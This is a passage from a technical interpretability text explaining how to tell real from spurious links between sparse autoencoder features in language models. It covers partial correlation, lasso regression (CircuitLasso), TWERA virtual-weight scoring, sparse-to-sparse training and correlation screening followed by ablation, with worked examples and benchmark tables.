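A pairwise correlation leaves out other available information, including the other features' activations and the weights of both SAEs. Several methods use this information to remove false edges without intervening on the model. Another method retrains the SAEs to make their features easier to link.

### Partial correlation

Suppose features A and B are in one layer and feature C is in the next. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.75 between B and C, and 0.6 between A and C. A correlation graph with a cut-off of 0.5 would connect both A and B to C.

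The partial correlation of A and C given B measures how closely A and C vary together after we subtract from each the part that a straight line can predict from B:

$$r_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \cdot 0.75}{\sqrt{0.36 \cdot 0.4375}} = 0$$

B therefore accounts for the whole correlation between A and C. The partial correlation of B and C given A is 0.56, so the edge between B and C remains.

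With more features, the inverse of the correlation matrix, called the precision matrix, gives all the partial correlations at once. In the example it is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 4.06 & -1.71 \\ 0 & -1.71 & 2.29 \end{pmatrix}$$

The partial correlation of features $i$ and $j$, given all the others, is $-P_{ij}/\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}$. A precision graph has an edge between two features when their partial correlation is not zero. Here it connects A to B and B to C, but not A to C, because the corner entry of $P$ is zero.

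Partial correlation relaxes the assumption that the comparison includes every correlated sibling, but only for siblings that have a feature and fire at the same token. It still leaves out causes in the reconstruction error or at earlier tokens. It also assumes that relationships are linear. For normally distributed data, a partial correlation of zero would mean that two features are independent once the others are known, but SAE activations are far from normal.

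A precision graph that covers both layers can even add false edges, because it also holds the other downstream features fixed. Suppose a downstream feature D is the sum of an upstream feature A and a signal U that the upstream SAE missed, while another downstream feature C depends only on U. If A and U are independent, A and C are uncorrelated, which is correct because A doesn't affect C. But among tokens with the same value of D, a higher A means a lower U and so a lower C, which makes the partial correlation of A and C given D −1. To estimate A's influence on C, researchers should hold the other upstream features fixed, but not the other downstream ones.

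Partial correlations are harder to estimate than ordinary ones because they require inverting the covariance matrix. A feature that never fires in the sample has no variance, so the matrix has no inverse, and near-duplicate features make the inverse unstable. The usual remedy is to predict each feature from the others with a regression that penalises large coefficients, and to draw an edge between two features where the coefficient is nonzero.

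Researchers can check a graph of feature correlations by rebuilding it from new samples of text and from shuffled data, in which each feature's activations are assigned to random tokens. If the real data give 1,000 edges and the shuffled data give 30, chance probably accounts for about 3% of the graph. Shuffling destroys all relationships between features, including those due to a common cause, so the shuffled comparison can't identify confounded edges.

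### Predicting each feature from all the earlier ones

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid conditioning on downstream features. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each downstream feature from all the features of an earlier layer:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_{A}\; \lVert Z_{\text{down}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{up}} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

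The matrices $Z_{\text{up}}$ and $Z_{\text{down}}$ contain the recorded activations, with one row per feature and one column per observation. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the predicted change in downstream feature $j$ for one extra unit of upstream feature $i$. The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the penalty. Regression with this penalty is called the lasso.

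Methods that recover causal graphs from data normally have to search for a graph without loops, which is the hardest part of the optimisation. Yin and colleagues skip this search because the model's layer order is known. They fix every coefficient from a later location to an earlier one at zero, which leaves a set of separate lasso regressions.

Knowing the order of the layers determines the direction of an edge but not whether the edge is causal. Identifiability theorems specify when data determine a causal graph, but Yin and colleagues state that they do not rely on these theorems. The theorems require the data to include every common cause, the noise to be independent and the relationships to be linear, and these conditions hold only approximately in a transformer. Yin and colleagues use the coefficients to rank dependencies and warn against reading the values as exact causal effects.

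They nevertheless call the resulting graph conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies, whether these come from omitted causes or from small real effects. But an omitted cause can also produce a strong dependency, which the penalty will keep.

### How accurate the regression is

Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They tested 16 synthetic cases and one real task, indirect object identification, in which a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and with EAP-ig, a version that uses integrated gradients.

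The error count in the table is the structural Hamming distance, the number of missing and extra edges. The error count and runtime are averages over all 17 tasks. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the method finds. Both are averages over the synthetic cases.

| Method | Errors | Runtime | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
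| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 0.852 | 0.491 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 0.514 | 0.299 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the runtime. In 11 of the 16 synthetic cases, the two methods made the same number of errors, with the same variation between runs. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors (2.84) than either method but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

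The benchmark leaves little room for methods to differ. Nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two edges, and the average is 3.3. A graph with no edges would therefore have 3.3 errors on average, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-ig. In four cases, CircuitLasso found none of the real edges. On the real task, the published averages imply about 16 errors for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP.

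The choice of inputs may also help the regression. Yin and colleagues combined ordinary prompts with the corrupted versions that EAP uses, which change the information that matters for the task. The data are still observational because the method doesn't edit activations, but they contain more relevant variation than a random sample of text would.

This accuracy test covers connections between model components such as attention heads and MLPs. SAE features have no known circuit to compare with, so Yin and colleagues offer a qualitative case study of them in GPT-2 small. They ran 8,551 sentences from a grammar dataset through the model, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each sentence, and linked features in successive layers. One path follows a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12.

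The same graph has an edge from a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both, such as "He said that himself was hungry." Averaging over tokens makes such edges more likely, just as scoring whole blocks of text did for "teaspoon" and "salt".

They also ablated features in the model and found that their circuits captured its grammar judgements about as well as circuits from an intervention-based method. This supports their choice of features but not the edges between them. They ablated edges by setting coefficients to zero in the regression, which tests the regression rather than GPT-2.

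### When the lasso picks the wrong feature

Near-duplicate features leave the lasso without a good reason to choose one over the other. Suppose two upstream features have identical activations, $z_1 = z_2$, and a downstream feature equals $z_1$. The following coefficients all predict it perfectly:

| Coefficient of $z_1$ | Coefficient of $z_2$ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
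| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the data and the penalty together do not determine the edge. If the two features differ slightly, the lasso tends to keep whichever fits the sample better, and a new sample can reverse the choice. A penalty on squared weights would divide the weight equally between the features, which is more stable, but one of the two edges is false if the model uses only one of the directions.

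The penalty can also lead the lasso to select one false edge instead of two real ones. Suppose a downstream feature is $z_1 + z_2$, where the two upstream features are independent and each has variance 1. A third upstream feature, $z_3 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, does not affect the downstream feature. The correct coefficients add up to 2. Using $z_3$ alone gives the same predictions with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the lasso selects it.

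These problems are worse when observations are scarce. The case study has 8,551 sentences but 32,768 upstream features per layer, so without a penalty, many different sets of coefficients could fit the data perfectly. The choice of penalty therefore strongly affects which edges appear. Refitting the regression on different halves of the text would reveal the unstable edges, though a false edge like the one from $z_3$ could appear in every fit.

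### Combining weights with co-activation

Regression tries to infer connections from activations, but part of the connection between two features is already known from the SAEs' weights. For SAE features on the residual stream, it is $v_i \cdot e_j$, the fixed part of the push through the skip connection. This number is the virtual weight between the two features. Ameisen and colleagues use features that can write to several layers, so they add up the decoder directions for all the layers between the source $s$ and the target $t$:

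$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

Virtual weights can be computed without any text, but many are irrelevant in practice. The features share one residual stream and their directions are not all perpendicular, so almost every pair has some virtual weight. A feature for Python indentation could have a large weight to a feature for French verbs that has no effect because the two never fire together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They and their colleagues turned to attribution graphs, which include only features active on a given prompt, mainly to avoid these weights.

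Discarding small weights does not solve the problem. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual virtual weights in a trained transformer affect the training loss and found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude.

Ameisen and colleagues use recorded activations to filter the weights. Their simplest measure, expected residual attribution, is the average push from feature $i$ to feature $j$, counting only tokens where $j$ is active:

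$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations, and $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, they prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

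$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the upstream feature's average activation, weighted by the target's. Four hypothetical upstream features with the same target show how it changes the ranking:

| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never fires with the target | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
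| Often fires with the target | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Strongly active on nearly every token | 0.01 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Usually silences the target | −0.90 | 0.05 | −0.045 |

TWERA removes the large but unused weight in the top row. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many more of the top connections made sense under TWERA than under raw virtual weights.

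TWERA also handles confounding better than correlation or regression. In the earlier "panic" example, two features had a correlation of 1 but read perpendicular directions. Their virtual weight is zero, so their TWERA is zero however often they fire together. This is because TWERA measures a causal quantity, the average effect along one known path, and the recordings are needed only to estimate how strong the upstream feature usually is.

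TWERA leaves out any effect that attention carries between tokens. With ordinary SAEs on the residual stream, it also leaves out any effect that passes through the MLP. It can therefore differ from the total effect.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of TWERA. Like correlation, it gives the strongest suppression a score near zero, as the bottom row of the table shows. They also found many connections with tiny virtual weights and high TWERA, like the one in the third row, which suggests that co-activation does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to describe the weights alone, but any summary of how a model behaves on a corpus has to depend on that corpus.

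A product of this kind can also give the same score to very different pairs. A weighted average activation of 1 might come from an upstream feature with an activation of 1 whenever the target fires, or from one that reaches 100 on 1% of those occasions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports the three factors of a similar score separately: the angle between the two directions, how often the features fire together, and how strongly they fire when they do.

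### Whether TWERA helps to predict steering

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether a feature's strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, help predict what the feature does. In one example, two features fire on the word "green" and promote similar words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The first feature had downstream connections to features for naming colours. The second was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer to a question about the hex value of green.

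The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
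| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, this improves the average rank of the right feature from about 2.4 to 2.1, where guessing would give 2.5. Anthropic calls the gain modest and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. The test used only ten groups and did not include lists ranked by raw virtual weight or by co-activation alone, so we can't tell how much combining them contributes. The test also measures whether the list as a whole is informative, so some individual edges could still be false.

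*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares the scores more directly, in the toy model by Olah and colleagues. It keeps only the highest-ranked virtual weights, sets the others to zero and measures how well the model still performs. It tests raw weights, TWERA and attribution methods that learn which weights to keep, and concludes that learned attribution is useful for finding the important weights. A learned ranking can account for weights that matter only in combination, but it requires training and repeated runs of the model.

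### Training features to correspond

All these methods use the SAEs as they are, including features that split, merge or disappear between layers. Kaneko and colleagues instead change the training with sparse-to-sparse learning (S2S), which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next.

Training has two phases. At first, each layer's model encodes the residual stream into 64 active features and uses them to predict the residual stream one layer later. In the second phase, it may use only 32 active features, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer. The next layer's encoder, which is already trained and stays fixed, turns the predicted residual stream into predicted features $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. The loss compares these with the features that the encoder finds in the real residual stream:

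$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2$$

The last layer has no successor, so it learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

Kaneko and colleagues measure how well features correspond by multiplying each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder, which gives one connection weight for every pair of features. In GPT-2 small, an average feature's five strongest connections made up 49.5% of its total absolute weight with S2S, compared with 20.6% with ordinary SAEs. S2S had the highest concentration on all eight language models they tested. It took about 1.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs.

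Some of the correspondence comes from the residual stream, which changes slowly from layer to layer. A control that copied the stream forward explained 32% of the variance in the next layer's pre-activations, against 59% for S2S. Another control mapped features to features without going through the residual stream. It concentrated 77% of the weight in the top five connections but explained only 31% of the variance, so concentrated weights alone are poor evidence of a good match.

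S2S relaxes the assumption that each feature has a recognisable counterpart in the next dictionary, but it does not remove confounding. Its decoder learns any relationship that helps predict the next layer, whether or not that relationship is causal. In the "Burkina Faso" example, the layer 4 feature for "Faso" would predict the layer 5 feature for "Burkina" almost perfectly, so S2S could strongly connect the two even though the edge is false.

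Kaneko and colleagues note that the connection weights are not exact causal contributions and that the measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective. They regard steering and ablation as better evidence. In GPT-2 Large, ablating the most active S2S features changed the output more than ablating other features of similar strength (0.229 versus 0.151). The experiment shows that these features affect the output, but it did not test whether one S2S feature influences the next.

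### Screening first, then intervening

The remaining option is to use correlation only to select candidates and then test them on the model. The costs scale differently at each step:

| Step | Computation | What one unit of work covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | One forward pass over the text | All pairs of features |
| TWERA | The same pass, plus one multiplication of the SAEs' weights | All pairs of features |
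| Sparse regression | The same pass, plus repeated fitting to the stored activations | All pairs in two layers |
| Gradients | One backward pass per downstream feature and token | All upstream features |
| Ablation | One partial rerun per upstream feature and text | All downstream features |

TWERA takes little extra computation once the correlations have been computed, because the formula for Pearson correlation already uses both sums in TWERA's fraction, $\sum a_n b_n / \sum b_n$, so it makes sense to compute the two scores together. A pair with a high correlation and a TWERA near zero is a good candidate for a false edge, unless attention or the MLP connects the two features.

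Sparse regression takes more computation than correlation. Yin and colleagues estimate that each fitting step takes a number of operations proportional to the number of observations times the square of the dictionary size. Computing all the correlations between two layers scales the same way but only has to be done once.

How much computation a screen saves depends on the question. To find out what drives one feature in GPT-2 small, a researcher without a screen would have to ablate all 24,576 features of the previous layer. Screening for the 20 best candidates reduces this to 20 ablations. Gradients could also answer the question, since 100 backward passes would cover every upstream feature for 100 firings of the target. They are a useful intermediate step, but they miss features that switch on only after an ablation.

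No screen is needed for the opposite question, which downstream features a given feature drives, because ablating the feature once on a text shows the change in all of them. For the same reason, a screen may save very little work when mapping a whole layer. If it keeps 20 candidates for each downstream feature, nearly every upstream feature may still be a candidate for at least one, and the researcher has to ablate almost all the upstream features anyway.

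The test should use different text from the screen, so that pairs selected partly by chance gain no advantage. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this for attribution graphs, using 300 held-out conversations to compare the weights of the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph with the effects of interventions. The weights and effects agreed well, but testing only the strongest edges can't show how many real ones the graph leaves out.

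To estimate that, researchers could ablate upstream features chosen at random, regardless of their scores. In GPT-2 small, ablating 100 features would measure about 2.5 million pairs with the next layer. Comparing these measurements with the screen would show what share of the selected edges are real and what share of the real edges the screen missed. With 100 texts per feature, this would take 10,000 reruns, each through only one layer.
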